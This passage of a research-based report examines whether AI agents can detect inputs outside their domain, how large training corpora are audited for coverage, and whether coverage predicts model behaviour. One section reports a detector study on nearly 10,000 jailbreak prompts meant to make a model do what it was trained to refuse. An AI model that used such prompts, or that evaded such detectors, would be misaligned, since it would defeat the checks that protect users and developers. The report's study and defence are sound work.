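The shop could restrict this last part by making customers choose from menus. Its domain would then be almost as easy to list as the inputs of the aircraft collision-avoidance system, but a web form would be enough and the shop would have no reason to use a language model. If the shop adds a box for "anything else we should know", customers will use it to send messages like the one about the burned hand.

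### Can the agent tell that it has left its domain?

A car has to detect when it leaves its ODD and then get to safety. Getting to safety is easier for a refund agent, which can hand the conversation to a person, although someone may have to finish a half-completed exchange. Detecting the exit is easy when it shows up in a database. An unknown order number, a foreign currency or an eleventh action can trigger the handover automatically.

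The message can't be checked so simply. Researchers have developed many methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) input, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that these don't determine whether a system is inside its ODD. For example, "refnd pls blendr brokn" is unusual text, yet it is within the shop's domain. A fluent question about whether a cracked gas hob is safe to use resembles much of the text on the web, but it is outside the domain, and a refund agent should not answer it.

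Even very large models still need a way to detect unfamiliar input. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), today's very large models remain "fundamentally bounded by their training data" and can still make confident mistakes on unfamiliar input. An agent's own confidence is therefore a poor way to detect such input.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for a better alarm inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. On familiar text this works well. On unfamiliar text the autoencoder tends to need more features, including rare ones, and its reconstruction is less accurate. They combine both signs in an energy score:

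F(x) = (reconstruction error ÷ its usual size) + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) ÷ p_i)

Here z_i is how strongly feature i is active, and p_i is how often it was active in training. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing, because log 1 = 0. A feature that was active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

To test the score, they needed text that was certainly new to the model, which they note is hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. So they trained a tiny model on simple children's stories with no typing errors, then tested it on clean stories and stories with errors added. They report the results as an AUC, the chance that a random corrupted story scores higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 0.5.

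| Method | 20% of words with a typo | 80% of words with a typo |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance (how far the internal activity is from normal) | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (how uncertain the model's predictions are) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When the corrupted stories had mistakes in 80% of their words, a detector with its threshold set two standard deviations above the average wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean stories and missed 0.2% of corrupted ones. But few people would need a detector to notice that many mistakes, and at 20% the detector was much less reliable. The best threshold also depends on the type and strength of the shift, which the shop won't know beforehand.

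The scores for clean and corrupted stories overlapped more on Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model with a broad training corpus. Suresh and colleagues suggest that its training data probably already included many typos. This is a problem for open-ended systems, because detection worked best where the training data were narrow and fully known.

They also tested Llama on nearly 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. A detector that counted the extra features distinguished successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for labelling every prompt unsuccessful. It wrongly flagged 32% of the unsuccessful prompts and missed 32.6% of the successful ones.

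A model can notice a problem and still handle it badly. When 5% of the words contained typos, the small reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano's score on a standard set of exam questions fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Newer and larger models may well do better, but the shop should still hand over automatically when an alarm goes off rather than leave the decision to the agent.

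Nobody has measured these error rates on the shop's messages, but they give an idea of the workload. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are outside the agent's domain. With the error rates from the heavily misspelled stories, staff would get about 328 alarms a day, including nearly all of the 100. With the rates from the jailbreak test, they would get about 3,235 alarms a day, only 67 of them genuine, and the agent would answer the other 33 out-of-domain messages itself.

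The shop has one advantage over the developer of a general assistant, because it can train on years of ordinary refund requests. The survey reports that further training on examples from within the domain can improve detection.

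## What can auditing tools establish about a very large corpus?

The kitchen shop has never seen the corpus behind the language model it bought. Even if the developer released it, nobody could read it all. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Researchers have therefore built tools that search, count and sort such corpora automatically.

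### Searching for exact words

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made 5 trillion tokens of text searchable with a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that follow. "To be or not to be" has six starting positions, and sorting them alphabetically gives:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, 5 and 6, and reports two occurrences. It finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, so a list of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

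Building the index for a corpus of that size took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores, and the index takes up 10 terabytes. Counting how often a phrase occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index in *Infini-gram mini* that needs only 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 machine-days, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most large corpora, would take 1,200 machine-days. Searching the compressed index is slower, and counting a long passage can take 25 seconds.

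An exact-phrase search can prove that a phrase is in the corpus, but a count of zero proves only that those exact words are absent. A search for "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen" could return nothing even if the corpus contained a hundred pages telling patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, to avoid ibuprofen.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's answer. It works on the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest stretch that occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the conversation. This takes 4.46 seconds for an average answer. A language model judged the top document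 relevant 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer, or as evidence for it.

OLMoTrace also performs poorly on reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variables had been renamed, which doesn't change what the code does. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name interrupts a match, so a long passage breaks into short fragments that many documents share.

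### Counting copies

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, ran 16 analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Their software finds copies by reducing each document to a short fingerprint and counting the fingerprints that recur. They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates.

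Duplicates inflate coverage by raising a cell's count without adding new content. The most frequent text in RedPajama is an entry from an index of plant names, with "null" where the publication should be. It occurs about 214,000 times, which would put a botany cell above almost any coverage threshold.

Fingerprints detect only exact copies. Those had already been removed from C4, another of the ten corpora, but Elazar and colleagues still found clusters of pages generated from a single template. One cluster came from a phone-lookup site that has a separate page for each number.

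### A grid of 576 cells

Counting cells requires sorting the pages first. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health and travel, and 24 formats, such as news articles and tutorials. They had a large language model label 100,000 pages, then trained classifiers about 3,000 times smaller to imitate its labels and ran them on the whole corpus. Combining each topic with each format gives a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 cells.

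They give the share of each topic and each format, but no count for each cell. However, they also found that topic and format are nearly independent, so multiplying the shares gives a reasonable estimate. Health makes up 6.5% of the corpus and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. Health forums should therefore contain about 0.065 × 0.008 × 200 billion = 104 million tokens. Other health cells work out like this, at roughly 1,000 tokens a page:

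| Format | Share of corpus | Estimated health tokens | Estimated health pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 3.0 billion | 3,000,000 |
| Product page | 11.5% | 1.5 billion | 1,500,000 |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 350 million | 350,000 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 104 million | 104,000 |
| Frequently asked questions (FAQ) | 0.4% | 52 million | 52,000 |

By the same estimate, the smallest of the 576 cells is FAQ pages on adult topics, with about 9,000 pages, so this corpus would have 100% coverage at a threshold of 5,000 pages. Actual coverage could be lower because some topics and formats tend to occur together. For example, technical documentation is concentrated in software development, which leaves less of it for fashion.

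Classifier errors distort the small cells most. The classifiers agreed with the large model on topic for 93.5% of pages and on format for 91.8%, but in the worst categories agreement fell to 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. These figures exclude pages where the large model was uncertain, which were 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. If topic and format errors are independent, the classifiers put about one page in seven in the wrong cell.

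Suppose the corpus has 13 million health pages, of which 52,000 are FAQs. If the classifier gets 8.2% of formats wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 23 formats, it will mislabel about 46,000 other health pages as FAQs and correctly label about 48,000 of the real ones. The health FAQ cell would appear to hold about 94,000 pages, nearly twice the true number. If the corpus had no health FAQs, the cell would still appear to hold about 46,000. Real mistakes probably cluster among similar formats, so the error in any one cell could be much smaller or larger. An auditor would have to read a sample of pages from the cell to find out.

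### Finer labels

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labels a far larger corpus in far more detail. Each of its 23.6 billion pages has labels in 12 categories, including subject (using a code based on the Dewey library system), page type, required level of education and technical correctness. The main labels occur in 14.1 million different combinations. The labelling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 chips. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $180,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

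The labels become less reliable as the subjects become narrower. Hojel and colleagues measured how often their classifier agreed with two stronger AI models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.88 for broad subjects such as science, 0.81 for narrower ones such as mathematics, and 0.63 for the narrowest, such as algebra. The two stronger models date from 2024 and the classifier from 2025, so current models would probably do better. But some of the disagreement must come from pages that fit several subjects, which a better model can't change.

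### What a filled cell means for drug interactions

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a corpus prepares a model to advise on drug interactions. The health topic in the 576-cell grid is too broad to help, because it also includes wellness and veterinary science. Finer labels come closer to what the hospital needs. Hojel and colleagues wrote a filter for medical pages that show some reasoning and that their classifier rated technically correct. The filter returned 235 million documents containing 433 billion tokens, 18 times as much text as the only earlier public collection of this kind.

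So the corpus contains a great deal of apparently sound medical writing. But if the hospital stocks 1,500 drugs, there are 1,124,250 possible pairs. Dividing the documents evenly would give each pair 209, but medical authors write more about some pairs than others, and most of the documents probably don't discuss drug interactions.

The hospital could go further with exact search. The index in *Infini-gram* can also find documents that contain two given terms. These more complex queries take under 200 milliseconds each, so checking all 1.1 million pairs would take less than three days. The hospital would then have a real coverage figure, based on its own list, counting rule and threshold.

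It would still have to interpret the figure carefully. The search needs to include brand names as well as generic ones, and a page may mention two drugs only because a pharmacy sells both. A page that wrongly calls a dangerous combination safe counts the same as a page that warns against it. Many patients also take three or more drugs, and 1,500 drugs form 561 million sets of three, which would take about three and a half years to check at the same rate.

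A good adviser also asks what else the patient is taking. Developers teach models much of that sort of behaviour in post-training, so counting web pages would not show whether a model had been taught it. Separate experiments are needed to test whether such counts predict a model's errors at all.

### Diversity scores

A diversity score measures variety without any list of subjects. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose one that estimates the effective number of distinct items in a sample. The user supplies a function that rates how similar any two items are, with 1 for identical items. For n items the ratings form an n × n table K, and the score is

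VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n, a set of numbers that describe how the items group together. If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If the items form groups that are identical inside and unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares.

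A corpus with 100 equally common and unrelated subjects, none of them pharmacology, would therefore score 100. A corpus with 60 such subjects, including pharmacology, would score only 60, yet the hospital would need the second one. Adding pharmacology to the first corpus as one page in every 100,000 would raise its score to 100.008.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants that give rare items more weight, and others that are more sensitive to duplicates. With a variant that strongly favours rare items (order 0.1), adding pharmacology would raise the score to about 100.6. An auditor still could not tell from the score which previously missing subject had been added.

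These scores help detect when a dataset has become repetitive, for example because a model wrote much of it. Friedman and Dieng's score cannot measure coverage without a reference set, although they consider it an advantage that the score doesn't need one.

### Datasheets and provenance audits

Documentation can provide information about a corpus that isn't in its text. A datasheet, for example, is a set of standard questions that a dataset's makers answer, such as how they acquired the data and what each item represents. Elazar and colleagues point out that several of these questions suit smaller, labelled datasets better than web corpora. They also found that makers of web corpora typically describe how they built a corpus but not what it contains.

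A provenance audit traces who produced the data, under what licence, and what has happened to the data since. It can show that a corpus includes a medical forum whose owners never agreed to that use, but not whether the forum's members ever discussed warfarin.

Records of what a corpus's makers removed are especially useful for judging its coverage. Hojel and colleagues started with 248 billion pages and kept fewer than one in ten. Their English-only filter removed half of the pages that had survived the earlier steps. From this record, a reader can expect the corpus to contain very little Maltese and understand why.

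### Which models can outsiders audit in full?

To audit a model fully, outsiders need the data from every stage of its training. OLMo 2 32B, which Ai2 released in 2025, is a well-documented example. OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data, from pre-training, a shorter middle stage and post-training. The post-training data make up only 0.03% of the total, so a percentage calculated over the whole corpus would barely reflect them. Researchers can also search the corpora used to train older models such as T5 and Pythia.

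As of late 2026, full audits remain possible only for research models of this kind. Most leading developers do not open their corpora, so outsiders cannot audit the models that most people use. Hojel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely disclose what their datasets contain, and that openness was declining. The summaries that the EU requires list sources but do not give access to the text. In principle, a developer could let an auditor search the corpus in private, or prove cryptographically which data it used.

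Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, is harder to audit than text. Developers seldom publish the environments, such as simulated computers, where the model makes these attempts. An auditor who obtained an environment would have to run it to see which situations it produces, because it may generate them as it goes. The attempts normally exist only in the developer's logs. Ai2 has published its reinforcement-learning dataset, but OLMoTrace's index presumably does not contain every attempt the model made.

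### Faults that partial audits have found

Partial audits are still worth doing because they have found real faults. Xu and colleagues checked whether questions from 24 widely used AI tests had leaked into three large corpora. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the corpus. Twelve of the tests had significant leakage. SQuAD, a reading test, had the most, with contamination of up to 40%. The correct answer usually appeared alongside the leaked question, so a model trained on this text could score well from memory.

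Audits have also led to repairs. Elazar and colleagues report that the makers of Dolma, a later open corpus, used their findings, including bugs in the software that removed duplicates, while building it.

The tests gave Xu and colleagues a list of strings to look for, so they did not need to know everything the corpora should contain. Auditors can look for missing subjects the same way if somebody supplies a list, as the hospital can with its pairs of drugs. For a general assistant, they could collect lists from pharmacists, tax advisers and electricians and report coverage for each list, but they would still not know how many of the assistant's tasks lie outside all of them.

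## Does coverage in training predict behaviour in use?

Suppose the hospital finds that a corpus covers 95% of its drug pairs. The figure is useful only if a model trained on that corpus gives better advice about the covered pairs than about the rest. In learning theory, good results in training are guaranteed to carry over to use only under strict conditions.

### Why a guarantee needs overlap

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel happens to be red, then gets photos in which that pixel is yellow. The rules "tell cats from dogs" and "tell cats from dogs, but swap the answers if the pixel is yellow" fit the training photos equally well, but they disagree on every new photo. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the training data don't exclude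 it.

Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that training and use draw on the same distribution of cases. Aaronson and colleagues first relax that assumption by asking how much rarer an event can be in training than in use. For a target error rate ε, they define

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of P_training(E) ÷ P_use(E), over all events E with P_use(E) ≥ ε.

The number of training examples that guarantees an error rate of at most ε is then proportional to 1 ÷ (ε × ρ), apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose snowy nights make up 5% of the images a pedestrian detector processes in use but only 0.1% of its training images, and no other event has a worse ratio. For any target error of 5% or less, ρ is 1/50, so the guarantee takes slightly more than 50 times as many images as it would if the proportions matched. If the training images include no snowy nights, ρ is zero, and adding other images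 cannot restore the guarantee.

Varied training data alone doesn't make up for a lack of overlap with the inputs a system receives in use. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) compares two cases. If every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, and the learner chooses from a finite list of rules, enough data will separate the right rule from the others. If some inputs can never appear, learning can fail even when the training data contain infinitely many different inputs. For instance, a training set with every even number may give no information about a rule's answers for odd numbers.

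Developers often try to correct a mismatch between training and use by reweighting the training data. If snow makes up 1% of the training images and 10% of the images in use, each snowy training image counts about ten times as much. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the method's two assumptions, that training and use share the same range of inputs and that the right answer for a given input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that the second assumption alone guarantees little. A guarantee also needs similar distributions and at least one learnable rule that works well on both. The paper describes pairs of tasks whose training inputs look the same, where reweighting greatly improves the results on one task and badly damages them on the other.

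Overlap also becomes harder to achieve as inputs become more detailed. Statisticians have this problem when comparing treated and untreated patients, because every kind of patient needs a reasonable chance of being in either group. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that this condition becomes more restrictive as the number of recorded characteristics grows. Suppose 100 unrelated attributes are each present in 50% of training cases and 60% of cases in use. Each attribute is only 1.2 times as common in use, but a case with all 100 is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as common. Even a short document has far more than 100 attributes, so nobody can expect strict overlap for open-ended text.

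### Assuming what stays the same

Without overlap on everything, a guarantee needs an assumption about what matters. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the right answer depends on only a few features of the input. If the true rule and the learned rule each use at most k features out of n, training and use have to match only on the features that those two rules use. Everything else can differ in any way. The number of examples needed is then roughly

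(d + k log n) ÷ ε,

where d measures how flexible the rules are. Searching for the right features is cheap, because going from a thousand candidate features to a million only doubles the k log n term.

This result supports the ordinary practice of listing a few attributes and ignoring the rest, provided that training and use match on the features that the *learned* rule uses, including any that are irrelevant to the right answer. For example, every snowy image in the pedestrian data might come from one camera with a bluish tint. If the network has learned to rely on the tint, it could fail on snow seen through another camera, even though light, weather and distance all match.

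A coverage figure therefore supports a prediction only if nothing outside the list of attributes affects either the right answer or the model's answer. Ice on an aircraft's wings is an unlisted factor that changes the right answer, and the red pixel is one that changes the model's answer if the model has learned a rule that depends on it. Engineers can look for missing causes like ice by studying the task, but they have to study the network itself to find out what it relies on.

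More test data from the training range won't show how a model will behave outside it. Suppose a model has seen daily temperatures from January to June. A steady rise and a yearly cycle could both fit, but they diverge by December. Aguilar, Hoelscher and Nagler (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show that infinitely many processes can fit the same training range within a fixed tolerance and then differ arbitrarily outside it. The developer has to supply what the paper calls a structural commitment, either deliberately or through the design of the model. For the temperatures, this could mean describing the date as a position on a circle, so that December leads back to January. This choice hardly changes accuracy inside the training range, so a test there can't show whether it was right. In the paper's controlled study, the right features were necessary but not sufficient for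 success outside the range.

### A model's coverage of good answers

Recent theory of language models also uses the word "coverage", but for a property of the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a "coverage profile" that measures how well a model covers good answers. It doesn't measure how many situations a dataset covers. The definition is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) ÷ π̂(y | x) ≥ N ].

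Here π is a reference source of answers, such as the distribution behind the training data, and π̂ is the model. The profile, Cov_N, is the probability that, for a randomly drawn prompt x and an answer y drawn from the reference, the model is at least N times less likely than the reference to give that answer. A low value therefore means good coverage.

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof of some formula, and three kinds of proof are possible:

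| Kind of proof | Reference | Model | Reference ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 30% | 19.5% | 1.5 |
| Counting argument | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

For N = 2, the model misses only the counting argument, so Cov_2 is 10%. Cov_N stays at 10% up to N = 20 and then drops to zero.

N corresponds to a number of attempts. In "Best-of-N" sampling, a model produces N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Suppose the checker accepts only counting arguments. One answer from the reference has a 10% chance of passing, while one from the model has a 0.5% chance. If the model produces 20 answers, the chance that at least one passes rises to 9.5%, so about 20 attempts make up for a ratio of 20. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. Reinforcement learning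 probably needs something similar, since a model can't learn from successes it never produces.

They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs. The usual measure of how closely a model matches its training data improved steadily during training, while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. The coverage profile was the better predictor of success when the models had many attempts at each problem.

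The profile is of limited use to an auditor because it generally can't be estimated from data. Its formula contains the true probability of each answer under the distribution that produced the data, which is unknown for web text. An exception is a model that learns from another model whose probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues propose substitutes that compare several versions of a model. These help a developer choose the best version but don't establish that it is good enough.

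Second, Chen and colleagues assume that the corpus already covers the task, meaning that the data distribution produces correct answers with at least some minimum probability. They then study how much of that ability the model acquires. If the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time, for example, a 1% coverage failure in the model can become a 10% error on the task. The hospital therefore can't use the theory to determine whether the corpus contains enough about its drugs.

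The profile also weights each answer by how often it occurs. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and a training set of 1,000 examples contains none. A model that gives this kind zero probability loses only 0.01 percentage points on the coverage profile. This weighting is sensible if a developer wants good average performance. But if the rare answer is the right response to an emergency, a safety assessor would want it counted as a separate cell.

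### Concepts and exponential data

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the broadest evidence that coverage matters. The researchers studied ten versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and 24 models that generate pictures from descriptions. People had credited such models with "zero-shot" ability, meaning success on concepts that were absent from their training data. Udandarao and colleagues checked whether those concepts really were absent.

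They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, such as "goldfish", "abbey" and "brushing teeth". They then searched the captions of the training data for each concept and used an image-tagging model to find it in the pictures. An example counted only if the concept appeared in both. Across models, tasks and datasets, performance followed roughly the same pattern:

performance ≈ a + b × log(number of examples).

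If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept adds five points to a score, the next five points require another 90,000 pictures. Most concepts were rare in every dataset examined, and so fell on the part of this curve where further gains require many more pictures.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequency predicted performance only because common concepts had more training pictures resembling the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar examples from a set of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. Frequency still predicted performance, and the trend also appeared with entirely synthetic data.

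A curve like this has no point at which a concept becomes "covered". Going from 10 examples to 20 raises the score as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. To set a coverage threshold, a developer has to first decide what score is good enough and then measure how many examples produce it.

The evidence has limits. The graphs average over concepts with similar frequencies, which hides differences among them. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. For example, an obscure aircraft variant is both less common than a goldfish and easier to confuse with similar aircraft. The models, which include early versions of Stable Diffusion, are now several generations old. Later work on language models has found a weaker relationship when researchers count strings of words instead of concepts.

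### Word sequences and wrong answers

The hospital could count word sequences more easily than concepts, since exact search needs no tagging model. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether such counts predict hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. They used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter RedPajama-INCITE models because the training corpus is public, and they indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of it.

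The models answered questions from three standard sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask for facts from memory, while CoQA supplies a passage that contains the answer. The researchers counted how often each question's sequences of one to five tokens occurred in the corpus, and did the same for the answers with shorter sequences. In the main analysis, an answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't exactly match an accepted one.

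The counts from the questions reached an AUC of about 0.6 on the two sets that rely on memory, where 0.5 is guessing, but had no measurable value on CoQA. The model's confidence in its answer was a better signal throughout. Very high frequency in the answers was misleading, because very common phrases were often templates that the model had repeated instead of answering.

Combining the counts with the model's confidence helped a little. On TriviaQA, a small decision tree classified 77.3% of answers correctly using confidence alone and 78.1% with the raw counts added. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose more, from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a simple cut-off on confidence alone reached 64.2%, and results varied widely between runs. Part of the NQ-Open gain also came from failures that were easy to classify, in which the model printed the marker that introduces a question and gave no answer.

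The counts did work well in one case, CoQA, where frequent occurrence of the answer itself in the corpus was a strong sign that it was correct. This relationship weakened when the researchers accepted near matches. String counts can therefore help predict correctness on a narrow task without predicting errors in general.

A more basic problem is that ordinary questions contain many strings that the corpus lacks:

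| Question set | Four-token sequences absent from the corpus | Five-token sequences absent from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 9.4% | 24.8% |
| TriviaQA | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| NQ-Open | 21.1% | 44.4% |

Many of these sequences are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". The index left out the books in the corpus, which may explain a few of the gaps. But the models were useful, which they would not have been if they had failed whenever a short phrase was new. If an auditor treated each five-token sequence as a cell, most of the empty cells would be harmless.

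Counting names gives better results than counting strings. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, which found that language models answer questions less accurately when the people, places and things involved are rare in the training data. That result agrees with the one for images and supports the hospital's plan to search for pairs of drugs. Zhang and colleagues tested small models from 2023, so their figures may not apply to current models.

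### Wider data against narrower data

Counting what a finished corpus contains shows only a correlation between coverage and behaviour. A better test is to change the data and see how the model changes. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with language models of 0.6 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 1.2 trillion tokens. They examined whether data that widen coverage have different effects from data aligned to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. "Benchmark shadows" is their term for gains on targeted tests without matching gains in broader ability.

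They imitated two effects of benchmark-focused data. One model trained on a random tenth of the first half of the data, repeated ten times, instead of on all of it once. Another trained on a version of the first half that a larger model had rewritten into common words and standard forms, for example by converting programs in various languages into a single language. Both models then trained on the varied data for the second half. Two more models trained on varied data throughout, one of them with a learning rate that stayed high.

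| Training | Weight matrices in the healthy range at the end |
|---|---|
| Varied data throughout | 78.6% |
| Repeated data, then varied data | 81.3% |
| Simplified data, then varied data | 77.2% |
| Varied data throughout, high learning rate | 61.2% |

A weight matrix is a block of numbers that training adjusts. The "healthy range" refers to values of a statistic that earlier work associates with well-trained networks. Zou and colleagues conclude that repetition does little lasting damage, but that removing variety has a persistent effect. They also report larger irregularities in particular layers of the model trained on simplified data.

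The table gives only weak support for that conclusion. The gap between varied and simplified data amounts to three matrices out of 224 (seven in each of 32 layers). The model with repeated data did better than the one with varied data, and the learning rate mattered far more than either change to the data. The comparison also relies on the models' weights instead of their scores on tasks, and the two can move in opposite directions. In a further experiment, Zou and colleagues removed duplicated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text. The share of healthy matrices fell from 61.6% to 58.9%, but average scores rose in four of five categories of task.

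Zou and colleagues' comparison of existing models does include task scores. AndesVL, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images, scored 96 on a test of questions about documents, close to a Qwen model's 95.3. On a test of visual mathematics, it scored 27.1 and the Qwen model scored 51.6. A training set focused on documents could produce this pattern, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. The experiments make it plausible that narrow data can inflate a benchmark score, but they don't show how much wider data would help.

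### Success on one unfamiliar test and failure on another

An auditor who can't inspect the training data might test the model on out-of-distribution (OOD) data instead. If the model succeeds, the auditor might infer that its training was broad enough for other unfamiliar data too. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined that inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*

They chose a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They took two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model further on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on that dataset and seven others. These are the scores of the largest models after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs:

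| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training examples) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did well on MNLI but did no better than guessing, which would score 50%, on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words. OLMo 2 did much better than OPT on PAWS and much worse on SciTail. Someone who tested the models on only one of these two datasets would therefore choose OLMo 2 if it was PAWS and OPT if it was SciTail.

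Scores on different tests often rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved each model at many points during training. For each OOD test, they predicted the model's score from its score on familiar data, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether these differences were correlated between tests. For example, if a model scored five points higher than predicted on MNLI, they could check whether it was also likely to score higher than predicted on PAWS.

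The researchers found no general pattern. Results on the same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, and larger models didn't give more consistent results. But the study covered only one kind of task, with very few training examples and no model above 32 billion parameters. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test data during pre-training. Newer models would probably score higher on most of these tests, but that wouldn't by itself mean that results on one test reliably predicted results on another.

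This makes "unfamiliar data" too broad to be one cell in a coverage claim. If a refund agent copes with misspelled messages, its developer still has to test how it copes with a new returns policy.

### Learning a rule that extends beyond the data

Models can also succeed far outside their training data, and variety in the training tasks seems to be part of the reason. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a simple kind of problem to study this for in-context learning, where a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt without further training.

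Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied ten numbers by ten weights and added up the products. The model saw up to 50 worked examples and had to predict the next result. The ten weights define a direction in ten-dimensional space. Goddard and colleagues chose one central direction and trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of it. An angle of 180° would include every possible task.

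With training angles below about 120°, the models performed well on new tasks within the training range and worse outside it. Above 120°, they performed about equally well in every direction, including directly opposite the centre of the training range. When the researchers added noise to the examples, this change happened at about 135°. Models that saw only a few different tasks memorised them, even when the tasks were spread widely.

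The result is less dramatic than the angle makes it seem, because in ten dimensions the directions within 120° of a centre make up about 94% of all directions, and those within 135° make up more than 99%. Training therefore covered nearly all directions before the models worked everywhere. Still, the unseen tasks weren't close copies of the training tasks. With training out to 120°, a task opposite the centre is 60° from the nearest training task. Models also had some success outside their training range once it reached about 45°, when the training tasks made up less than 1% of all directions.

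A method that made the best possible use of the training distribution would never have succeeded on the opposite side, because it would treat tasks there as impossible. The models did better because they learned something more general than their data required. Wider training also had a drawback, since narrowly trained models did better within their own range than a general-purpose method when the prompt contained only a few examples. A developer with a strictly bounded task may therefore prefer narrow data.

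In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) examined the internals of models to find out why variety helps. Their small transformers learned patterns such as ABB, in which the second and third words match, and ABA, in which the first and third match. For example, the next word should be "shoe" after "cup tree tree, lamp shoe" and "lamp" after "cup tree cup, lamp shoe".

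The researchers tested whether a model represented the abstract roles A and B or had only learned habits about particular words. They replaced its internal representation of one role with that of the other and measured the flip rate, which is how often the model's answer switched to the one the other pattern would give. A high flip rate means that the model's answer depends on the abstract role.

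| What the researchers varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words | Near 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

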